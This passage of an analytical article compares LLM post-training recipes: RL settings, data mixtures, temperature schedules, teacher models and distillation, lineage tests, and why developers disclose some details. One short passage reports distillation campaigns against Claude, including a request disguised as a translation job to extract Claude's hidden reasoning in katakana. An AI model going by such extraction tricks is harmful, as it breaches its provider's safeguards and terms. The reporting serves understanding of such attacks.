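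Khatri and colleagues found that loss averaging over tokens, advantage normalisation and prompt order mostly affected efficiency. The type of loss and the numerical precision of the model's final layer affected the performance ceiling, and higher precision alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Their combined recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling of those they compared. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, so this split between settings that affect efficiency and those that affect the ceiling may not hold for agentic training. If it does, the length limits missing from the table matter more than the prompt order.

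Numerical precision is one detail that few people would think of as part of a recipe, and the way a model selects tokens for attention is another. GLM-5 attends to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens at a time. Zhipu found that when the software could select slightly different tokens for identical input, performance collapsed after a few RL updates. Zhipu fixed this by using a slower operation that always selects the same tokens for the same input.

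DeepSeek describes a similar problem with restarting interrupted rollouts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an interruption in every 10,000 tokens, and a model is equally likely to write 10,000 or 50,000 tokens. A short rollout finishes without interruption 90 per cent of the time, and a long one 59 per cent. If the system discards interrupted rollouts and samples again from scratch, about 60 per cent of the finished ones will be short. Training would then favour short answers even though the reward does not. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the rollout stopped.

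### Shares of prompts and shares of training

A domain's share of a data mixture can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is measured in examples or tokens. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives both for the SFT mixture of a 3-billion-parameter model, which contains 93,733 mathematics examples, 50,000 coding examples and 820,039 instruction-following examples. Instruction following makes up 85 per cent of the examples but only about 35 per cent of the response tokens, compared with 37 per cent for mathematics and 28 per cent for code. Developers could therefore describe this mixture as balanced or as dominated by instruction following, depending on the unit they use.

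The problem was worse during distillation. Gao and colleagues used RL to train one specialist each for mathematics, code and instruction following, then distilled all three into one student with MOPD. Instruction following supplied 20.3 per cent of the prompts but only 0.99 per cent of the tokens that contributed to the updates, because its responses were about one twenty-fifth as long as the others. On instruction following, the student closed less of the gap to the specialist than it did on mathematics or code.

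They made three corrections. The first gave each domain a target share of tokens, and the second shifted training towards whichever domain was still furthest from its teacher. The third recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, because several updates reused the same rollouts and the old values were out of date. The table gives scores before and after the corrections, along with some alternatives.

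| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Mean | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Ordinary MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Mixed RL | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Corrected MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| Three separate RL specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |

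Ordinary MOPD performed worse than mixed RL and task arithmetic, although it had beaten both in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. After the corrections, it beat both again. The result comes from one small student model, and the instruction-following scores come from a single pass through each benchmark. Still, the balance between domains determined which consolidation method looked best, and developers rarely report that balance.

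The way the loss adds up tokens also matters. Zhipu's formula for reasoning RL first averages over the tokens in each response, so a response of 1,000 tokens has the same total weight as one of 9,000. Moonshot divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so in a batch with one response of each length, the longer one would have 90 per cent of the weight. "Balanced" prompts would therefore mean something different in the two recipes. GLM-5's cross-stage distillation uses Zhipu's loss with a different advantage, so it should be less prone to the imbalance that Gao and colleagues found.

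The weights w_i in DeepSeek's distillation objective are similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek says only that they typically reflect the importance of each expert. Even if it published their values, readers could not tell how much each teacher counts without also knowing the number of prompts per domain and how DeepSeek averages over tokens. If two teachers have equal weights, but one has four times as many prompts and responses 25 times as long, that teacher could contribute a hundred times as many tokens as the other.

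Fixed domain shares may not be best. *D³-MOPD* (August 2026) describes a scheduler that tracks how quickly the student is approaching each teacher and adjusts the shares during the run. With four teachers and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 student, it closed 97 per cent of the average gap between student and teachers, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary MOPD. It matched ordinary MOPD's best performance in about a third of the rollout steps.

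With such a scheduler, no single set of percentages describes the mixture. Zhipu's software for agentic RL can also adjust task sampling ratios automatically, and Reflection changed Beam's mixture five times. To repeat these runs, a reader would need the percentages over time or the rule that set them.

### How hard the prompts are

Zhipu gives the clearest account of a difficulty filter. For reasoning RL in mathematics and science, it kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. Requiring that stronger models can solve a problem probably also removes some problems with wrong reference answers, because no model would reliably give the same wrong answer.

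This filter depends on the number of rollouts per prompt. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. With eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 8 per cent, and without one GRPO gets no training signal. With 32 rollouts, as for GLM-5, the chance is about 27 per cent. A developer that copied the filter but not the group size would waste much more of its compute.

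The advantage formula also affects how much hard problems influence training. Zhipu and Moonshot both subtract the mean reward, but only Zhipu then divides by the standard deviation. If one rollout in 32 succeeds, its advantage is about 5.6 under Zhipu's formula and 0.97 under Moonshot's. If half succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 under Zhipu's and 0.5 under Moonshot's. The rare success therefore has nearly six times the advantage of a common one under Zhipu's formula, but only about twice under Moonshot's. All else being equal, the same hard problems would have more influence in GLM-5's recipe than in Moonshot's.

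For search tasks, Zhipu removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. A question that the model gets right 5 per cent of the time has about a 66 per cent chance of being kept, compared with about 6 per cent for one it gets right 30 per cent of the time. Zhipu then removed questions that an early search agent could solve in a few steps, and used another agent to reject those with several valid answers or inconsistent evidence.

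Even this description isn't enough to recreate the prompts, because it defines difficulty relative to particular models. Zhipu names public sources, such as the programming site Codeforces and the dataset TACO, but a developer whose old model was weaker than GLM-4.7 would keep different prompts from them.

### Opposite temperature schedules

A language model gives each possible next token a probability p_i. Sampling at temperature τ replaces these with

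p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the least likely appears about 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.6 and about 10 per cent at 1.4. A higher temperature produces more varied attempts but also more bad ones.

Moonshot and Zhipu changed the temperature in opposite directions during RL, according to their reports from mid-2025. For Kimi K2, Moonshot started with a high temperature so that the model would explore, then lowered it because continued randomness made the output less reliable. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu raised the temperature when the average reward stopped improving, choosing the highest value that reduced performance on a validation set by no more than about 1 per cent. The companies don't mention either schedule in their accounts of RL for K2.5 and GLM-5, so it is unclear whether they still use them.

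Both could be right, partly because RL usually makes a model more confident, which changes the effect of a fixed temperature. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 before training, and 0.95 and 0.05 after. To keep sampling the second token a fifth of the time, the developer would have to raise the temperature from 1 to about 2.1. Raising the temperature during training may therefore only slow the loss of variety.

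The tasks also differ. Moonshot recommended its schedule for creative writing and complex reasoning. In writing, a reward model usually gives even similar drafts slightly different scores, so training can continue with little variety, and random mistakes late in training do harm. When rewards are 0 or 1, variety matters for longer. A model that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will succeed in all eight rollouts 43 per cent of the time, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. If a higher temperature reduces the model's success rate to 80 per cent, all eight rollouts succeed only 17 per cent of the time.

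Experiments support parts of both approaches. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares temperatures early in a long run. Rewards were higher at first at 0.6, but both rewards and AIME scores then fell sharply, and a higher temperature overtook it. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, raising the temperature from low to high worked better than keeping it fixed. Variety declined to similar levels at every fixed temperature, but training failed if the temperature was so low that variety started below that level. So a low starting temperature can work if it isn't too low, and 0.6 may have been too low for the model in *Scaling Up RL*.

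A short test early in training is unlikely to show which sampling temperature works best. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) reports that early differences between temperatures are often negligible and that their ranking can reverse later. Its proposed method avoids choosing a single temperature by sampling each prompt at several.

Even the phrase "from high to low" is ambiguous. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a schedule that lowers the temperature within each rollout:

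τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min),

where t is the token's position and d controls how slowly the temperature falls. With τ_max at 1.2 and d at 10,000, the first token has a temperature of 1.2, and the temperature reaches 1.0 after about 1,800 tokens. As training continues and responses get longer, d increases, so the high-temperature part gets longer too. A developer could use this schedule alongside a rising or falling temperature across updates, and a report that mentions only "temperature annealing" would fit any of these.

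### Releases that go beyond a report

Some developers fill many of these gaps by publishing their training materials. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the final weights and the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for each stage. A reader can count the prompts in each domain and rerun the filters. The information still missing is mostly outside Ai2's control, such as the training data of other developers' models that wrote some of the examples.

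NVIDIA releases much of the Nemotron post-training data, and others build on it. Gao and colleagues, for example, used Nemotron data for instruction following in both SFT and RL. But the public recipe for Nemotron 3 Super uses only part of the original data, so following it exactly wouldn't reproduce NVIDIA's training.

Xiaomi released training environments for MiMo-V2.6 and showed training progress on a live dashboard. An environment includes the task and a way to check it, so it is more useful to another developer than a written description of either. A dashboard can show whether the reward was still rising when the run ended, but someone repeating the run would also need its prompts and settings.

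Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives unusually full information on compute. If every GPU ran for the full four weeks, the RL campaign used about 7 million GPU-hours, or about four GPU-minutes per rollout. By comparison, Moonshot plots K2.5's scores on image tasks against RL compute, but the compute axis has no numbers. Reflection also spends nearly fifty pages on post-training, with a separate section on each of the agentic expert's task areas. Another team could use these sections to build similar tasks, but not the same ones.

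Such releases are still unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. But the ten criteria printed with the finding come from that software definition and don't mention training data. The data requirement is in the OSI's separate 2024 definition of open-source AI, under which developers must provide enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

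Mozilla's count also depends on which sixteen releases it considered notable. In the introduction to the same publication, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code.

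## Which teacher models are named, and which are not

Developers use "distillation" for learning from very different teachers. DeepSeek V4 learned from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained itself. Small Qwen3 models learned from larger ones, according to Hugging Face. Ai2's Olmo 3 learned from text written by other companies' models.

One recipe can use both a lab's own models and outside models as teachers. The final teachers of Nemotron 3 Ultra were NVIDIA's own specialists, but the reasoning specialist had earlier learned from solutions written by another company's model. A diagram that shows only internal teachers can therefore be accurate and still omit an outside model used earlier. On Interconnects, Timbers said he suspected that the Chinese labs distill both leading closed models and their own specialists.

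The student can also come from another developer. DeepSeek generated reasoning traces with R1 and trained small Qwen and Llama models on them, so those models started from Alibaba's or Meta's weights and had R1 as their teacher.

### What a teacher can supply

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer has to run the teacher on its own machines to get them. The teacher can still be another developer's model, since anyone can download an open-weight model and have it score a student's text.

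A closed model is usually available only through an API, which accepts requests from other programs and returns the text the model generates. Some APIs also return probabilities for a few likely tokens in the model's own reply, but these are not enough to score a long attempt by another model. So a developer who uses a closed model as a teacher normally has to use trace distillation.

Distillation is also harder when the teacher and student have different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. For example, if the student splits a word into "distill" and "ation" but the teacher splits it into "dist" and "illation", the teacher has no ready-made probability for the student's first token. Researchers can work around this by matching the underlying bytes, but choosing a teacher with the same tokenizer is simpler.

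Text from an API may also leave out the teacher's reasoning, which is the most useful part. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic generally shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A student trained on these summaries learns from data that contains a question, an outline and an answer, but not most of the working.

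An outside model can influence a recipe without writing anything that the student imitates. Zhipu used GPT-5.2, among other models, to decide which problems were hard but solvable for GLM-5. Other developers use models as judges in RL. A judge that picks the best of eight responses conveys at most three bits of information per prompt (log₂ 8 = 3), while a written solution can run to thousands of tokens. Developers rarely describe judging as distillation, but a judge's preferences can shape a model's style over a million prompts.

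Timbers explained on Interconnects that Ai2 made the preference pairs for Olmo 3's DPO stage from the answers of larger and smaller models in the same family. Training pushed Olmo 3 towards the larger model's answers and away from the smaller one's.

### How developers word it

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, said that its SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Ai2 released the data, so others can inspect it. NVIDIA also discloses outside sources. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, write that the Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. They ask what a US order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement will mean for models trained on its outputs.

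Google is less specific about Gemma 3's teacher. Hugging Face quotes the Gemma 3 report as attributing the post-training to "knowledge distillation from a large IT teacher", where IT means instruction-tuned. This gives the teacher's type and rough size but not its name, so readers can't look up its scores and calculate how much of the gap the student closed, as they can for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. For Gemma 4, Hugging Face only infers that Google used distillation, because the recipe sounds similar.

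| Model | What is known about its teachers | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote most of the SFT data | What those models had learned from |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten internal specialists, one of which learned from another company's model | How much of the final ability came from the outside text |
| Gemma 3 | A large instruction-tuned model | Which model it was, and how its developer trained it |
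| Qwen3 (small models) | Larger Qwen3 models | Where the larger models' training text came from |
| DeepSeek V4 | More than ten internal specialists | Who wrote the text for the specialists' own SFT |
| Kimi K3 | Nine internal specialists | Who wrote the text for the specialists' own SFT |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three internal specialists and no third-party distillation | Which models judged answers, tested problems and wrote prompts |

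For V4 and K3, "internal teacher" refers to the specialists used in the consolidation step. A specialist is internal if the developer trained it, regardless of what text it learned from, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether the recipe used an outside source earlier.

### What Microsoft's denial covers

Microsoft AI makes the strongest claim of independence. It says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". It argues that imitation gives models abilities faster but makes them harder to steer and less robust in long RL runs.

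Microsoft also says that it pre-trained on no text it had generated with language models and no open training datasets, and that it kept Hugging Face and similar sites out of its web data. Where a language model helped extract text from web pages, it could only keep or delete passages, not add its own. Microsoft promises only "an effort" to avoid and remove AI-written text that was already on the web. A complete guarantee would be hard to give, because the web pages run to September 2025 and the books and journals to March 2026, by which time a great deal of published text came from chatbots.

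In post-training, MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason from its own successful rollouts. The reward model for helpfulness began as a version of Microsoft's base model and learned only from human preferences. So by Microsoft's account, neither the text the model imitates nor its main measure of helpfulness involves a competitor.

Other models did a lot of the supporting work:

- Models in four tiers of ability attempted the science and mathematics problems, and their success rates determined each problem's difficulty rating.
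- When the strongest of these models rarely got the reference answer, a judge compared its usual answer with the reference. Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer.
- Language models turned multiple-choice questions and proofs into open questions, and wrote instruction-following prompts along with their grading rubrics.
- A pipeline of model calls produced more than 150 simulated tool-use environments and 130,000 tasks.
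- AI judges scored style, safety, honesty and parts of the agentic work.

Microsoft doesn't name these models where it describes the steps, so they could be its own or somebody else's. Elsewhere, it does name one outside model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba that turns text into lists of numbers. Microsoft used it to find documents with nearly the same meaning, which affected which documents MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on. Microsoft also took its tokenizer, o200k_base, from OpenAI.

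All of this is consistent with the denial if distillation means training a model to reproduce another model's answers, but the denial doesn't mean that no outside model was involved in preparing the data. The same applies to synthetic prompts. In RL the model learns to respond well to the prompt, not to reproduce it, but whoever writes the prompts and rubrics decides what the model practises and what counts as success.

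### The dispute over closed models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objected to competitors using it to take abilities from Claude at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

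Anthropic gave much larger figures in September. Сизов reports nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about three quarters of the total, made between May and July through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February case, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of a campaign.

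Many of the requests were aimed at Claude's hidden reasoning. Сизов quotes one disguised as a translation job, with an instruction to render Claude's previous working memory in Japanese using only katakana.

Two days before Anthropic's September publication, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

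The agencies specified which teachers were used for which students, which makes some of their claims easier to check. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so neither of those US models could have been used to train the original versions. They could have been used for later versions, such as V3.2, but then the dates in the advisory are wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available early enough to have been used for the original versions.

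The agencies also said that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. The overview of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one case of illicit distillation involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, but it doesn't attribute the case to a lab. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have collected data in that time and added it late in the recipe, but Fable 5 is very unlikely to have shaped the whole recipe.

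Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law. According to the same article, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of mishandling their own users' data, which ended up in requests to Claude.

Anthropic can see who sent requests and what they asked for, but not what a lab did with the replies. Some of the traffic may have had purposes other than distillation, since the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

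### How much such data adds

The analyst Ben Thompson wrote that distillation now happens during RL and is becoming more important to model performance. Lambert disagreed on both points in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argued that the strongest closed models would be too expensive to use as teachers throughout RL, and that they grade too unreliably to give a large gain. Anthropic had said that DeepSeek and others used Claude in an RL-like pipeline, but Lambert thought the number of samples was very small, enough to start off an internal model or run a small experiment.

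He thinks closed models help mostly in SFT and mid-training, where a student model can imitate their written reasoning before RL begins. The benefit is probably greatest when a lab enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a research physics benchmark on which US labs are far ahead. A lab could collect physics prompts, have a leading model answer them, and use the answers for a first round of SFT. It would still have to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL before its model came close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

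Lambert puts a typical SFT dataset at around a million prompts. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, but one training example can contain many exchanges. If an agentic task takes 50 requests, 151 million exchanges amount to about three million tasks, before the developer discards the failures. That would still be plenty for SFT, so the volume doesn't support the idea that there was too little data to matter, but it also doesn't show that the data were decisive.

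Lambert expects SFT, and with it distillation from closed models, to account for a smaller share of performance as RL grows. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The Olmo team and the OpenThoughts team, which built a public set of reasoning examples, found it very hard to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and often a smaller, unexpected model worked best.

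If that is right, labs have less reason to depend on Claude or GPT, because an open-weight model may work just as well as a teacher. Lambert uses this to argue against the charge of "distillation washing", the idea that open-weight models merely pass on what they got from closed models. But both claims could be true. If a DeepSeek model had been trained on Claude's outputs, another model trained with it as the teacher could inherit something from Claude, even if the developer never sent Claude a request.

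Training the same base model twice with the same RL, once with the closed-model data and once without, would settle the matter. Neither Lambert nor the US agencies have results from such an experiment, and only the accused labs could run it on their actual recipes.

### When a weaker teacher works better

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring that a strong model must have had a strong teacher. The study, separate from the MOPD comparison by Ma and colleagues, used one student and changed only the model that scored its text.

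The student was Qwen3.5-9B, and the test was 172 difficult programming problems with partial credit. Two of the teachers were much stronger Qwen models. The third was the student's "future self", a copy of the student after 124 RL updates. Ma then trained the original student for ten OPD updates with each teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Teacher's probability relative to the student's | Student's score afterwards |
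|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.10 |
| Future self | 14.65 | 98% | 13.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 89% | 3.68 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34.99 | 88% | 3.24 |

The student nearly doubled its score under the weakest teacher and lost about half of it under the stronger ones. The third column measures how close each teacher is to the student. It compares the geometric average probabilities that the two models assign to the reasoning tokens the student wrote before training. A difference of about ten percentage points per token accumulates over the student's reasoning, which typically ran to more than 50,000 tokens.

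The student's reasoning during training collapsed to about 1,500 tokens under the stronger teachers. Ma suspected that these teachers were pushing the student to stop once it had drafted a program, but this idea correctly predicted the direction of change in only one of the four runs used to test it. The cause is still unclear.

In mathematics, Ma registered the prediction before running the experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 47.4 to 55.2 per cent when its teacher was its own RL-trained successor, but only to 48.2 per cent with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher. But the successor had an advantage because it had already been trained on the problems used for distillation. In both fields, the more effective teacher was also a descendant of the student. Shared descent may matter in itself, since Ma hasn't tested whether an unrelated teacher equally close to the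 student would do as well.

These experiments used token probabilities, which a closed API doesn't supply, so Ma's SFT results are more relevant to the dispute over Claude. After training on 1,704 solutions by Kimi K3, the student scored 0.33, and only 22 per cent of its programs compiled. After training on 1,110 solutions by Flash-Next, it scored 6.88, slightly below its starting score. It still learned something from Flash-Next, because its average best score in five attempts rose from 15.1 to 20.2. This fits Lambert's view that strong teachers are hard to use, although about a thousand examples is a very small dataset by his standard, and a student with 9 billion parameters may have trouble learning from text that a much larger one could learn from.

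A developer can therefore improve a model considerably without a stronger teacher, but first has to train the future self. Its RL took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours, about 22 times as many as the distillation that followed, and a language model helped rank the programs in more than half of the updates. The student also ended far below the two strong Qwen models. It started as a finished Qwen release, and Alibaba used larger models to train its earlier small ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer could reach the frontier without ever using a stronger model as a teacher.

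If Microsoft's account of how MAI-Thinking-1 was trained is correct, the model shows that high scores alone don't prove that a lab learned from a competitor. It scored 97.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

### What outside tests of lineage can show

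Outsiders can test a model's weights or its outputs for signs of its ancestry, and the two kinds of test reveal different things.

Tests on weights check whether two models share a starting checkpoint. Models trained from separate random initializations have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. Such a test could show that DeepSeek's small R1 students began as Qwen or Llama models, but not that they were trained on R1's outputs, because distillation transfers behaviour without copying weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test against Claude, because its weights aren't public.

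Ma measured how faint a teacher's trace can be in a student's weights, even when the lineage is known. The teacher was a later version of the student, trained with RL, and the student recovered 85 per cent of the teacher's gain. Yet only 0.39 per cent of the change in the student's weights lay along the main directions in which RL had changed the teacher's. That is about 19 times what chance would produce, so the link is detectable. But detecting it requires the starting model, the student and the teacher, and developers seldom release all three.

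Tests on outputs measure whether two models behave alike. The simplest is to ask a model what it is. Some Chinese models have answered that they are Claude, which Lambert attributes to next-token training on Claude's text, where such phrases recur. This answer is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because public web pages also contain conversations with Claude. The lack of such an answer is even weaker evidence that no distillation occurred, because a developer can remove every sentence that names a competitor from the training data.

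Other tests compare style, preferred words, token probabilities or which problems two models get right and wrong. In Ma's experiment, the student and its teacher did well on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.78 after allowing for what the starting model could already do. Token probabilities were less clear evidence. The trained student's divergence from the teacher was 21 per cent lower than the starting model's on text the student had written, but only about 4 per cent lower on text the starting model had written. A tester who chose the starting model's text could easily have missed the relationship.

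Even an accurate test can mislead when there are many candidates. Suppose a test correctly flags a true teacher 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an unrelated model 5 per cent of the time. If one of 20 candidates is the true teacher, the test will flag on average 0.95 true teachers and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 unrelated models. A flagged model is then as likely to be unrelated as to be the true teacher. An error rate also holds only for the kind of models on which researchers measured it. A test that works well on small students just after SFT may fail on a model that has also gone through months of RL.

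AI-written web text makes it more likely that a developer will be wrongly suspected of training on a competitor's outputs. MAI-Thinking-1's main pre-training phase covered 30 trillion tokens. If 1 per cent of a corpus that size were AI-written text that the filters missed, it would amount to 300 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in a deliberately generated SFT set of a million examples with 10,000 tokens each. SFT affects a model's style much more per token, but a developer that never generated data with a competitor's model could still release a model that sounds like it.

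Two models may also make similar mistakes because their labs bought problems from the same vendor, downloaded the same public reasoning data or used the same model as a judge, even if neither model taught the other. A shared tokenizer doesn't prove that one model taught another either, as MAI-Thinking-1's use of OpenAI's tokenizer shows. Tests of a model's outputs are most convincing when they find something rare and specific, such as long passages that match another model's private replies and appear nowhere on the web. Usually only the company that operates the teacher has the records needed to look for such matches.

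## Why developers disclose some details and withhold others

Few developers publish a list of their teacher models, although doing so could settle most arguments about which ones they used. Many explain their algorithms over several pages but leave out data shares that would fill a few lines. Developers seldom give reasons for these choices, so an outsider has to compare what they publish with what each likely motive would lead them to publish. Fear of competitors, for example, should lead a developer to withhold findings that were expensive to obtain, and fear of lawsuits should lead it to withhold where its data came from.

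### How much companies disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored disclosure at 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89 per cent of the scores. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

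The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But the researchers had made the test harder and kept only nine indicators unchanged. Only half as many companies submitted their own reports as in 2024, and companies that do so score considerably higher. The drop therefore probably overstates how much companies changed their practices, although some did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the December 2025 edition as current.

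Several indicators concern matters that a post-training report might cover:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| All stages of the model's development, and the objective of each | About half |
| The models it derives from, including any teachers | 7 |
| The capabilities that post-training was meant to improve | 7 |
| The size of the training data | 5 |
| How it organises the staff who build and deploy the model | 3 |
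| The compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 |

These figures are only a rough guide to the recipes of 2026. The companies chose their main models in May 2025, so the index scores DeepSeek on R1 and Alibaba on Qwen3. Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to take part, and Zhipu did not reply. The indicator on stages checks only whether a company lists them all, regardless of where it draws the boundaries between them.

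### Competition

If competition drives disclosure, we would expect developers to share methods that rivals could work out and withhold the results of expensive experiments. The reports mostly fit this pattern. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all explain their RL objectives for V4, GLM-5 and K2.5, but omit the number of updates, the total compute and the values of the constants in some formulas. On the transparency index, companies earned 26 per cent of the available points for compute and 15 per cent for the properties of their data, compared with 69 per cent for how they release their models.

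Lambert said on Interconnects that the division of compute between pre-training and post-training is the hardest decision to get out of labs. This division reveals where a lab expects progress or thinks it is weak, which a rival could use without knowing anything about the lab's algorithms.

Methods are also harder to keep secret than numbers. Researchers who change employers remember how an algorithm works, but may not remember what share of the training data came from each dataset. After visiting most of China's leading labs in spring 2026, Lambert reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that researchers there move between labs as readily as those in the US. A lab that publishes a method may therefore be giving up only a few months' advantage.

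Competition does not explain the exceptions. IBM met all 34 of the index's indicators on how it built its model. It also published a cost estimate of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, including $2 million for post-training and the related experiments. Reflection gives the number of GPUs and the length of the main RL run for Beam. For a young company, a run on 10,500 GPUs may be worth advertising, and a leading lab may have little to learn from IBM's small model. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that each company's priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures.

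### Reputation and recruiting

A developer that wants recognition is likely to name and diagram its new methods and describe routine work briefly. Moonshot's K2.5 report, for example, names Toggle, Agent Swarm and zero-vision SFT but leaves the order of some training steps unclear. Xiaomi centered its account of MiMo-V2-Flash on MOPD, a name other developers now use. NVIDIA gave only two paragraphs to Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixed RL stage, which used a familiar technique but improved the model more than MOPD did on most of its benchmarks.

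New methods also need more explanation than old ones, so a developer with no interest in fame might divide a report's space in the same way. Giving an existing design a new name would be better evidence that a developer wants recognition. Kuaishou's "Specialize-then-Unify" is nearly such a case, because it describes a design similar to one in Xiaomi's report from about two months earlier, but Kuaishou may have developed it independently. Zhipu's cross-stage distillation is a counterexample to the idea that developers use space to seek recognition, since it was unusual enough to promote but gets only two short paragraphs in the GLM-5 report.

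A good reputation helps with hiring. Lambert reports that the other Chinese labs respect DeepSeek for its research taste, and that researchers often choose an employer based on its current standing among their peers. Labs also have to disclose things outside their reports when they hire. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied recruitment advertisements because a lab that needs particular skills has to name them. An advertisement seeking people to build search environments could reveal a priority months before the model's report appears.

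### Selling hardware and services

NVIDIA earns money when other companies train models, so it has a reason to help them. This gives it more reason to publish materials they can use than a polished account of one model, and it does publish datasets, configuration files and step-by-step documentation for Nemotron. It also has less reason to worry about a competitor copying its recipe than a company that depends on selling access to its model, because the competitor will probably need NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA has not said that these incentives motivate it, but they would explain why it shares batch sizes and learning rates that other developers leave out.

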